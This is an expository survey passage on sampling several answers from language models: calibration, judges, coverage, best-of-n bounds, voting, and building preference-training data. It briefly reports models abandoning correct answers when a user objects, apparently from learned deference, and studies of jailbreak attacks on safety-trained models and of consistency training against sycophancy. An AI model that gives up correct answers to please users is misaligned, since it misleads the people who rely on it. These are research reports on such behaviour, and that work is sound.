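Grouping repeated answers gave the best result for all seven models on both datasets. Without grouping, the repeats split the probability. If a model would assign 90% to Canberra but the answer is listed as three separate options, each might get 30%, so agreement among the samples would lower the score when it should raise it. The grouped version was also better calibrated than P(True). Its average Brier score across the seven models was 0.092 on trivia and 0.169 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.156 and 0.215 for P(True).

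The judge therefore doesn't need the counts, but a list still might not work as well as independent samples. If all the samples agree, the question has only one option besides "None of the above", and if they differ widely, it has many, so the number of options still reflects the output distribution. A list of five different answers would always produce five options, even for a question the model never gets wrong. Running the same test with options from a list would show how much this matters.

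Adding a "none of the above" option may also help little when every sampled answer is wrong. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely.

Showing candidates to a judge can make it more overconfident. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on questions with one correct answer, of which it got 48% right. Its average P(True) was 79% without other candidates in the prompt and 88% with them. The format may explain why candidates improved calibration in Cao and colleagues' study but worsened overconfidence in this one, since the probabilities of multiple-choice options must sum to 100%, unlike true-or-false ratings. But Cao and colleagues also used base versions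 of their Qwen3 and Gemma models, while this Llama model was post-trained.

### When the judge has already answered

In these experiments, the model wrote its answers in separate contexts and judged them in a new one. Having the model list and rate several candidates in the same output takes less compute, but leaves the reasoning behind a wrong answer in the context when the model rates it. A model that reuses a faulty shortcut in its next solution, as Qwen3-14B did on the problem whose answer was 735, could also use that shortcut to confirm its previous solution.

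A model asked to reconsider an answer in the same conversation may change it out of deference to the user rather than doubt about the answer. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and replied to their answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned correct answers and others kept them, and their accuracy before the challenge did not explain the difference. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that raters may have rewarded models for giving way politely.

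A new context removes both influences, but the same model still writes and judges the answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. We would expect this if a model finds its own mistakes especially plausible.

If a judge also favoured its own work, this bias would matter little when all the candidates come from one model, since the judge would favour them all about equally. The bias would be a bigger problem when a model has to choose between its own answer and one from a person or another model.

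The order of the candidates can also affect the judgement. Ding traced some of the agreement among GPT-4.1's answers to a preference for options in certain positions, and a judge that reads several candidates at once may have the same preference. Suppose a judge would give Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% if position had no effect, but being listed first doubles an answer's odds. Canberra then gets 75% when listed first and 43% when listed second, so the order determines which city gets the higher probability. Averaging the two results gives 59%, close to the unbiased 60%. With five candidates, putting each one in each position once takes five calls, which reduces the computation saved by using a list.

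### The chance of at least one correct answer

If each of n independent attempts is correct with probability q, the chance that at least one of them is correct is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This chance is called coverage. For q = 0.3 and n = 5, it is 0.83 if the answers are independent. Dependence can greatly raise or lower it. If the model copies its first answer four times, coverage stays at 0.3. Under the copying rule described earlier, which gives any two answers a correlation of 0.5, coverage is 0.53. If only five answers are plausible and the model lists all five, coverage is 1.

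Avoiding repeats helps much less on hard questions. If the answers in a list are correct with probability q on average, coverage cannot exceed n × q, however varied the answers are. With q = 0.05 and n = 5, the limit is 0.25, and independent attempts already reach 0.23. A list can do much better only if its answers are more likely to be correct than independent ones, for example because the model uses information from its earlier attempts.

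The formula applies to one question at a time, and putting an average accuracy into it gives too high a result. Suppose a model has a 60% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is 30%, for which the formula gives 83% with five independent attempts, but those attempts would produce a correct answer to only 49% of the questions.

### What the guarantees for best-of-n assume

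Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to the same prompt, scores each with a reward function, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward function is often another model that predicts raters' preferences. Selection shifts the distribution of returned responses away from the model's original distribution. Developers commonly measure this shift with the KL divergence because a model that moves too far may lose abilities it had before.

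Many papers give this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the expression is only an upper bound. It is easiest to derive for a model that almost never repeats a response. Give every response a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its reward, so that the rank of a single random response is uniform. The chance that n independent responses all rank below u is uⁿ, so the best one has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Its divergence from the uniform distribution is

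∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 5, this is 0.81 nats. If responses can repeat, the true value is smaller. For example, a model with two equally likely responses has a divergence of 0.55 nats at n = 5. Its divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The step that uses uⁿ requires independence. Suppose a model has five equally likely responses and writes a list that contains each of them once, in random order. Every position follows the output distribution, so the list passes the test for unbiased shares. But the best response is always selected from this list, compared with 67% of the time from five independent draws. The divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats, about twice the supposed upper bound.

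With this kind of dependence, a weaker bound of log n on the divergence still holds if the distributions at the n positions average to the output distribution, because selection can then multiply a response's probability by at most n. There is no such limit if the list prompt changes what the model writes. The divergence is infinite if the selected response is sometimes one that the plain prompt never produces.

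Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best of n responses beats a fresh response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because n + 1 independent responses with different rewards are all equally likely to be the best. For n = 5, the limit is 83%. The best response from the list of all five wins 90% of the time, counting ties as half a win, but the best from a list of five copies wins only 50%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives similar bounds for other divergences. For example, swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives a bound of n − 1 − log n, or 2.39 nats for n = 5. A developer who selects from lists can't rely on these figures without checking what the lists contain.

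### Votes and checkers

Majority voting returns the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is correct with probability 0.6, a majority vote over five attempts is correct 68% of the time. If the model instead copies its first answer four times, the vote is unanimous but correct only 60% of the time. If each independent attempt is correct with probability 0.4, voting over five lowers accuracy to 32%, because it favors the model's more likely answer, which is now wrong.

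A perfect checker, which recognizes a correct answer whenever it sees one, would succeed 99% of the time in the first case and 92% in the case where voting fails. It judges each candidate separately, so it doesn't matter how the candidates depend on one another as long as one of them is correct. Voting treats each repetition as new evidence, which is justified only if the model reached the answer again without copying it. When every answer in a list is different, each gets one vote and no answer has a majority, but the same list could be ideal for a checker.

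Real checkers make mistakes, and extra candidates give them more chances to do so. Suppose a checker accepts 96% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the software returns the first answer it accepts. If 30% of independent candidates are correct, 80% of the accepted answers are correct, and sampling more candidates will not raise that share. If only 5% of candidates are correct, the share falls to 34%. High coverage on hard questions therefore helps little unless the checker is accurate.

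*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on the same candidates. Five low-cost models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, then chose one of their own three. Of the 500 sets of programs, 457 contained a correct one.

| Selection rule | Correct programs returned |
|---|---|
| The model chooses | 376 |
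| The model chooses, with the first non-empty program as a fallback | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

The public examples are sample inputs and outputs that come with the task. Running them uses no model tokens, so replacing the judge with them cut costs by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. Much of the judge's poor result came from failing to return a usable choice, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the judge's judgement. But good selection also mattered. In the 98 sets that contained both correct and incorrect programs, running the public examples selected a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 times for keeping the first non-empty program.

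On mathematics problems, which have no such examples, the model's own choice was barely more accurate than a vote. On the same 292 sets of three answers, the judge with a fallback was correct 186 times and voting 182 times. The difference could easily be noise, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. One model, Qwen3-Next, wrote a correct answer for 38 of 60 problems but picked it for only 30, so better selection would have helped that model without more candidates.

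### Parallel and sequential candidates at equal cost

In principle, independent sampling doesn't maximize either coverage or accuracy, so researchers have tested whether a model does better when it uses the same number of tokens to improve its earlier answers. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports that, with three, six or nine answers per question, answers written in sequence did better than a vote among independent ones in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, where it solved 76.7% of the problems with six sequential answers and 30.0% with six independent ones.

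The token limit probably explains much of this. Each independent answer had at most 4,096 tokens, which may be too few for a competition problem, while a sequence of six could build on the same work for 24,576 tokens. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of longer reasoning more than the effect of making answers dependent. Consistent with this, sequences of six answers had an average advantage of 22 percentage points on competition mathematics but only 4 on graduate-level science questions.

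Their comparison of voting rules also suggests that answers in a sequence provide little independent evidence. They tried seven ways of weighting the answers, some favouring early ones and some late ones. With six answers, all seven gave exactly 66.7% for Qwen3-30B on the 2025 AIME, as would be expected if most sequences had settled on a single answer.

Some tasks need continuous reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task with many steps that had to be carried out in order. It gave a Gemma 3 model that did not reason in writing enough parallel samples to match the tokens used by a model that did. Voting among the samples helped only slightly, far less than written reasoning did.

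The gap can almost disappear when each attempt has enough tokens to finish. On the 2024 AIME, *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compared repeated revision of one answer with a method that writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them and refines the result. With 442,000 tokens each, revision scored 90.4% and the mixed method 90.6%. The mixed method's longest chain of dependent steps was 172,000 tokens, so it could finish much sooner.

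Comparing costs in dollars leads to a similar conclusion. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 48 of 60 mathematics problems when it criticized and revised its answer, at 9.6 cents per problem. A vote among three independent answers solved 50 at 14.4 cents, and letting the model choose among the three solved 52 at 17.6 cents. These differences in score are too small to rank the methods. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer at 10.3 cents, so paying for a stronger model may yield more correct answers than paying for more candidates.

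*Think More or Read More?* (2026) likewise found that revision brought small gains for the extra tokens it used. It also found that voting among independent answers did at least as well as debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers before they vote. Reading other answers can improve each vote, but it makes the votes less independent.

Revision often stops helping because the model's answers stop changing much. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) measured this anchoring over whole runs in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*. They call a set of answers an attractor if a run that enters it is unlikely to leave. To find attractors, they grouped similar answers and estimated the probability of moving from one group to another. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four steps.

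An attractor is harmless if it contains the correct answer. Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question and estimated that at least 7.7% of attractors were harmful, trapping a run on wrong answers when another run had reached the right one. Since about three quarters of runs ended in an attractor, escaping the harmful ones could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

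They then picked one of three models at random for each step, since one model may get stuck on an answer that another would not. Coverage rose to 3.3 percentage points above that of parallel samples from the same mixture of models, so using several models does not by itself explain the gain. However, mixing also made runs more likely to abandon correct answers, and in one test the strongest model alone had the best final accuracy despite its lower coverage. A schedule that balanced the two approaches improved final accuracy by just over 2 points on two benchmarks.

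Large systems now combine parallel and sequential candidates. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, ran 16 independent threads on each programming problem. In each thread, a model wrote a program, checked it and revised it, for up to 16 rounds. The system then chose the program that passed the most of the model's own checks. It broke ties in favor of the earlier round, because a wrong criticism can lead the model to spoil a correct program. The system was as accurate as a perfect checker choosing from 16 independent programs by the underlying model. It used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, and its model was specially trained both to check programs and to carry out the full procedure.

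### Reading all the candidates before answering

Another way to use independent samples is to put them all into one prompt and ask for a final answer. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi et al., 2025) trains a small model to do this with the output of a larger one. *GenSelect* (2025) has a reasoning model compare the candidates and pick one. The prompt contains summaries of the candidates, because including their full reasoning gave no significant benefit in early tests.

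A model that writes a new answer could combine good steps from several flawed candidates. But Qi and colleagues found that the new answer is often a copy of one candidate, according to *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which therefore trains models only to select. Training for selection also requires less checking, because researchers can check all the candidates once beforehand, whereas they would have to check every newly written answer.

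When a model reads four wrong candidates and still gives the right answer, it may have combined their useful parts, or it may have solved the problem again. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-4B-Instruct the same competition problems with and without four candidates. The model had written the candidates in separate runs, and each one ended at its first answer.

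| Correct candidates out of four | Model reads the candidates | Model solves the problem afresh | Vote among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all the candidates were wrong, reading them nearly halved the model's accuracy. When two or more were right, reading them helped a lot, but a vote did at least as well without another call to the model. (The vote's 7-point lead could be chance, as could the benefit of reading when one candidate was right.) The model's main advantage over voting was therefore on problems where the correct answer was in the minority or missing from the candidates.

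Whether that advantage is worth an extra call depends on how often such problems come up. Suppose 80% of sets contain at least two correct candidates, 10% contain one and 10% contain none. Reading the candidates would then give the right answer 79% of the time, and voting 78%. On harder problems, reading would beat voting by more, but a fresh attempt would more often beat both.

Seeing wrong candidates seems to have made the model work less on the problem. It wrote an average of 1,737 tokens after reading four wrong candidates and 8,310 when it solved the problem from scratch, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer thinking tokens when it could see its earlier solutions. The model also tended to repeat the candidates. On the AIME problems, 85% of its wrong answers matched one of them, compared with 37% when it hadn't seen them.

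When Farmanfarmaian replaced the candidates with solutions to other problems, accuracy was still 16 points lower than for a fresh attempt, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched one of the irrelevant answers shown. Unrelated code in the prompt had hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the harm may come more from presenting text as candidate solutions than from its length. However, the models differ greatly in size, and a stronger model might ignore the irrelevant solutions.

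Farmanfarmaian also tried showing the model only the candidates' answers. When at least two were correct, this worked almost as well as showing the full solutions, with a difference of less than one percentage point when he scored the last answer in each response. In those cases, the model may have been mostly counting votes. If so, it needs independent candidates for the same reason a majority vote does.

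## Making preference data from candidates

Developers can also turn a choice between candidates into training data by storing the winning answer with a losing one, then training the model to favour the winner. Without human raters, they usually sample both answers independently from the same prompt, which may suggest that answers from a list are unsuitable.

### Learning from a comparison

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

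P(y₊ beats y₋ | x) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer beats another with the same reward half the time, and one whose reward is lower by 1 about 73% of the time.

Developers can fit r with a separate reward model and then use reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the two steps. As in the derivation of typicality bias, the best model under a KL penalty has π ∝ π₀ exp(r/β), where π₀ is now the model before preference training. The reward is therefore β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO minimises

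L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss also falls if both answers become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one drops by a larger factor.

### Pairs without human raters

The simplest method is to sample several answers separately and rank them with a judge or a scoring rule. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for research agents. It scores several attempts at each task and pairs each of the best two with each of the worst two, which gives four pairs. Each of these attempts appears in two pairs, so one wrong score can spoil half the pairs for a task.

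Researchers can also prompt a model for a good answer and a bad one, either in one output or with two separate prompts. Another method is to have a model revise an answer into a better one. When answers are short enough to compare, software can instead label the most common answer as preferred and the least common as rejected.

### Whether the two answers must be independent

The probability of a labelled pair has two factors:

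p(y₁, y₂, label | x) = p(y₁, y₂ | x) × P(label | x, y₁, y₂)

The reward appears only in the second factor, which takes the two answers as given. Any dependence between the answers is in the first factor, which drops out when a developer fits the reward. This dependence therefore does not bias the fitted reward if the label depends only on the two answers. But it does distort how often each answer occurs, which an uncertainty estimate is meant to measure.

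Dependence between candidates can even make the data more informative. If a model answers Canberra 97% of the time and Sydney 3%, two independent samples differ only 5.8% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a pair of identical answers. A list of two different answers always provides a comparison to train on.

The choice of pairs still matters. If the data only compare Canberra with Sydney, they contain no direct information about Perth. A reward model that can't fit every comparison will fit the most frequent ones best. Both problems can occur with independent samples too.

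The argument depends on labels that reflect only the texts, and some methods of making pairs violate this condition.

### Labels that come from the prompt

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) argued early on that the two answers in a preference pair can come from different prompts rather than being sampled independently from one. They gave a model two versions of each prompt that were as similar as possible, for example one asking for a "harmless" reply and the other for a "harmful" one. They automatically labelled the answer to the prompt that asked for the better reply as the preferred one. For comparison, they sampled two answers from the ordinary prompt and had the same model judge them. They used each set of pairs to train a reward model and then a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

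The table shows how people rated the trained models' outputs in 200 comparisons per task. The two scores add up to 9. The last column comes from another test, in which a judge relabelled the pairs from the contrasting prompts. It gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels.

| Model that made the pairs | Task | Contrasting prompts / judged samples | Prompt labels preferred to judge's |
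|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 86% |
| LLaMA 7B | Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 86% |
| LLaMA 7B | Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 89% |
| LLaMA 30B | Harmlessness | 4.71 / 4.29 | 55% |
| LLaMA 30B | Helpfulness | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47% |
| LLaMA 30B | Story outlines | 4.76 / 4.24 | 36% |

The small model was better at writing a good and a bad answer than at telling them apart. When the larger model judged the texts, its labels worked about as well as labels based on the prompts, and better for outlines. Current models are far stronger judges than either of these, so the case for labelling by prompt is probably weaker now.

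Prompt labels also teach something slightly different from quality. If the model writes the answers separately from a good prompt x₊ and a bad prompt x₋, the reward that fits the labels exactly is

r(x, y) = log p(y | x₊) − log p(y | x₋)

This reward measures how strongly an answer suggests that it came from the good prompt. If the bad prompt makes a sneering answer 50 times as likely as the good prompt does, that answer's reward is −3.9, even if everything in it is accurate. A model trained on such pairs may learn to avoid sneering without learning to avoid errors. When both answers come from one context, they can contain further clues to which prompt produced them, such as "unlike the answer above".

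A model may also fail to produce the kind of answer a prompt asks for. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for convincing but wrong solutions to 50 school mathematics problems. When they requested each solution in a separate call, only 34% were wrong. A developer who trusted the prompt would have labelled a correct solution as the bad one about two thirds of the time. Verbalized sampling with reasoning before the answers raised the share of wrong solutions to 89%, and the wrong solutions were more varied. In-context candidates were clearly better for this purpose, though the developer would still need an answer key to remove the 11% that were correct.

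They then trained a model on 1,000 correct solutions, labelled +1, and 1,000 solutions meant to be wrong, labelled −1, rather than on pairs. Accuracy was 34.1% with the correct solutions alone. With wrong solutions added, it was 34.4% when they came from separate calls, 33.4% when they came from lists and 36.8% when they came from the best version of verbalized sampling. With about 1,300 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences are weak evidence.

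The loss function is also doubtful, because for a solution labelled −1 the printed formula reduces to log(1 + π(y | x)), which is almost zero for any long text. If a solution has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003, and the training signal against it is roughly 0.00003 times as strong as the signal for a correct solution. Unless the software averaged over tokens, the wrong solutions hardly affected training. DPO avoids this problem by comparing each probability with its value before training.

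Asking for a good answer and then a bad one in the same output adds a further risk, because the label then follows position. Liu and colleagues found that later answers in a list tend to be worse, and later answers may also differ in ways unrelated to the request. Varying which answer the prompt requests first would break the link between label and position. A judge could then label the answers without knowing which was meant to be bad, reading them in both orders because judges can favour a position.

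### Revisions and mismatched authors

A revised answer depends on the original by design. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps. The researchers made four sets of preference pairs from the same 32,000 prompts and used each set to train Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the first set, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to Llama's answer, a method called CLAIR. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer without seeing Llama's, and that answer was always the chosen one. In the third, a judge chose between two of Llama's samples, and in the fourth, it chose between other models' answers.

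The table shows the mean change in score, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints on the June and August 2024 versions of a benchmark of hard questions. APO-zero is an alternative to DPO that explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's.

| Pairs | Word overlap | DPO, June / August | APO-zero, June / August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 43% | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 |
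| Two of Llama's answers, judged | 39% | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18% | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's own | 24% | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 |

The top and bottom rows give the most direct evidence that the two answers need not be independent. In both rows, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Llama wrote the rejected one, and training went far better when GPT-4 Turbo had read Llama's answer first. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote independently raised the scores by 0.5 and 2.7 points, so those answers were not the problem. More likely, the independent pairs differed in many ways that had nothing to do with quality, and the model learned those differences.

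However, revisions had a clear advantage over judged samples only when training used the other loss, not DPO. The study's largest gain, 7.65 points, probably overstates what a developer would get, because it comes from the checkpoint that scored best of 18 on the benchmark used to compare them.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar problem in safety training. They trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs from several sources, then tried to make them give harmful answers. The safest models came from pairs in which both answers were the model's own and a reward model picked the best and worst. The worst results came from automatically choosing a stronger model's answer. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but attacks still often succeeded. A simple classifier could tell the chosen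 answers from the rejected ones, which suggests the models had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

Scores on five general benchmarks barely changed with the source of the pairs, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem. Using a reward model to select among several models' answers was safer than always preferring the stronger model's answer, but less safe than using answers from the model being trained.

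### Whether the model should write its own pairs

Later work has tested more directly whether preference data should come from the model being trained. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same automatic judge to label a model's own answers and existing answers from other models. The table shows the change in each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers.

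| Model | Own answers | Existing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

After Zephyr had trained on the existing answers, the result reversed. A second round with its own answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for another round with existing ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers to learn what raters prefer, and then good answers of its own to refine. Zephyr's results fit this conclusion well, but Phi-2 gained little from either source, so there is less evidence that every model goes through both stages.

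*CroCo* (2026) reports a result closer to Llama's. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on preference pairs made from its own answers. With pairs from aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the answers rather than to their quality, but aya-3B is smaller and may have written worse answers.

A model can learn from the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answers don't always have to be better than its usual ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial goal, increasing the number of bold sections in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers with fewer sections lowered the number, but DPO raised it when the chosen answer had more sections than the rejected one,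 even if both had fewer than 5.9.

Answers from a list are an intermediate case. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as pairs generated by the model being trained or by a recent version of it. Listed answers meet this definition, but the model wrote them for the list prompt, and DPO usually trains its answers to the plain prompt. If the model gives a bad answer to the plain prompt 20% of the time, halving that probability prevents one bad answer in ten runs. If the bad answer appears only in lists and would occur once in a million plain runs, halving its probability makes no noticeable difference. Software with access to token probabilities can score each listed answer under the plain prompt and drop those that the deployed model would almost never write.

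A deliberate mismatch between prompts can be useful. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes a comparison method that runs a model on a clean prompt and on a version wrapped in text meant to mislead it. DPO then trains the model, when given the wrapped prompt, to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one. The preferred answer may be unlikely under the wrapped prompt, which is the reason for the training.

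A researcher could isolate the effect of listing by drawing one set of pairs from lists and another from separate runs, having the same judge label both sets from the text alone, and training one copy of the model on each set. Filtering a set of listed pairs by their probability under the plain prompt would show how much of any difference comes from the change of prompt.

### Votes as labels

For questions with short answers, agreement can replace the judge. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem. They paired a solution that reached the most common answer with one that reached the least common, and usually skipped problems where no answer got at least half the votes. Each pair's loss has the weight

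w = (votes for chosen answer − votes for rejected answer) / number of samples

If Canberra gets six votes and Sydney and Melbourne get one each, the weight is 5/8. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after two rounds of training, with one answer per problem.

| Source of the labels | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
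| Votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |

The model trained using votes did almost as well as the one trained using the answer key, although it was also trained on thousands of extra problems written by a model. Using the vote margin as a weight raised accuracy in the first round from 58.5% to 61.0% on school mathematics and from 15.9% to 17.4% on competition mathematics.

A higher vote threshold makes the preference pairs more reliable but leaves fewer of them. On competition mathematics, requiring 10% of the votes gave 6,700 pairs, but the chosen answers were correct only 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. Requiring 70% raised that gap to 68 points but left fewer than 700 pairs. Accuracy after one round was highest with a threshold of 50%, at 17.4%, compared with 15.4% and 14.8% at the two extremes.

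An answer's vote count depends on the other answers in the list, whereas a judge's verdict depends only on the two texts in the pair, so the argument that dependence is harmless does not apply to votes. If all the answers in a list are different, each gets one vote and every weight is zero. If the model mostly copies its first answer, that answer may get seven votes out of eight and a weight of 0.75, though it is no more likely to be right than a single sample. This repetition would count as confidence in both the threshold and the weight.

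In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, the share of votes for the most common answer rose with each round of training on votes, and they had to draw extra samples at a higher temperature to find answers to reject. In the second round on school mathematics, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 61.0% to 63.9%, while the accuracy of a vote among eight answers fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. Training had given the single answer some of the benefit of voting. But the method also reinforces a wrong answer that wins the vote, so a high agreement rate may be a weaker sign of correctness after training than before. Anyone who uses the agreement rate as a confidence score should recalibrate it on questions with known answers.

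### Training for variety

Preference training often makes answers less varied, but choosing pairs differently can counteract this. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of answers and set one quality threshold for chosen answers and another for rejected ones. They choose the rarest answer above the first threshold and reject the most common answer below the second.

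In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. For 10,000 outputs, the table gives the number of distinct names, cities and jobs, each divided by the number of valid outputs and then averaged over the three. Each method has two versions, one that uses pairs made in advance and one that uses new pairs made during training.

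| Training | Distinct values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 46% |
| DPO, pairs made in advance | 20% | 99% |
| DPO, new pairs | 9% | 100% |
| Diverse, pairs made in advance | 45% | 99% |
| Diverse, new pairs | 54% | 100% |

The DPO pairs only taught the model to prefer valid outputs to invalid ones, yet variety fell. New pairs made this worse, probably because a model that repeats itself also produces repetitive training data. The diverse method helped more than it appears from the percentages, because the untrained model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs, and the share of distinct values usually falls as a sample grows.

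The diverse method depends on how common each answer is, so a list of distinct answers would be a poor pool of candidates. Every answer would appear once, and Astrid would look as rare as any other name. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried measuring rarity by the model's own probability for the text, which worked about as well when they made the preference pairs in advance.

The quality threshold matters most when a question has one correct answer. If the question asks for Australia's capital and the reward model scores Sydney about as highly as Canberra, the method may choose Sydney because it is rarer.

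The pairs selected for training need to be varied, as well as the pool they come from. In preliminary experiments, *DIVE* (2025) found that the variety of the selected examples affected the variety of the trained model's answers more than the variety of the whole pool did. *DIVE* removes extreme outliers before selecting varied answers, because the most unusual answers are often bad.

Variety can also come from the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with several methods, asking for five problems per call when they used lists or verbalized sampling. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small Qwen models on them in the ordinary way, without preference pairs. The table shows the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

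| How the model wrote the problems | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No synthetic problems | 32.8% |
| Separate calls | 30.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 33.2% |
| List prompt | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

Problems from separate calls made the models worse on average, while problems from lists made them better. Lists beat separate calls in five of the six combinations of problem writer and trained model, and verbalized sampling beat lists in all six, though sometimes by less than half a point. In this experiment, asking for a list with probabilities seems to have helped more than asking for a list alone.

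The training problems can follow any distribution and still produce the gain, as long as they cover many kinds and make sense. One example that Zhang and colleagues print describes a line from corner A of a triangle as the bisector of the angle at corner C, which is impossible. A solver will probably give an answer anyway, and the small model then learns from it.
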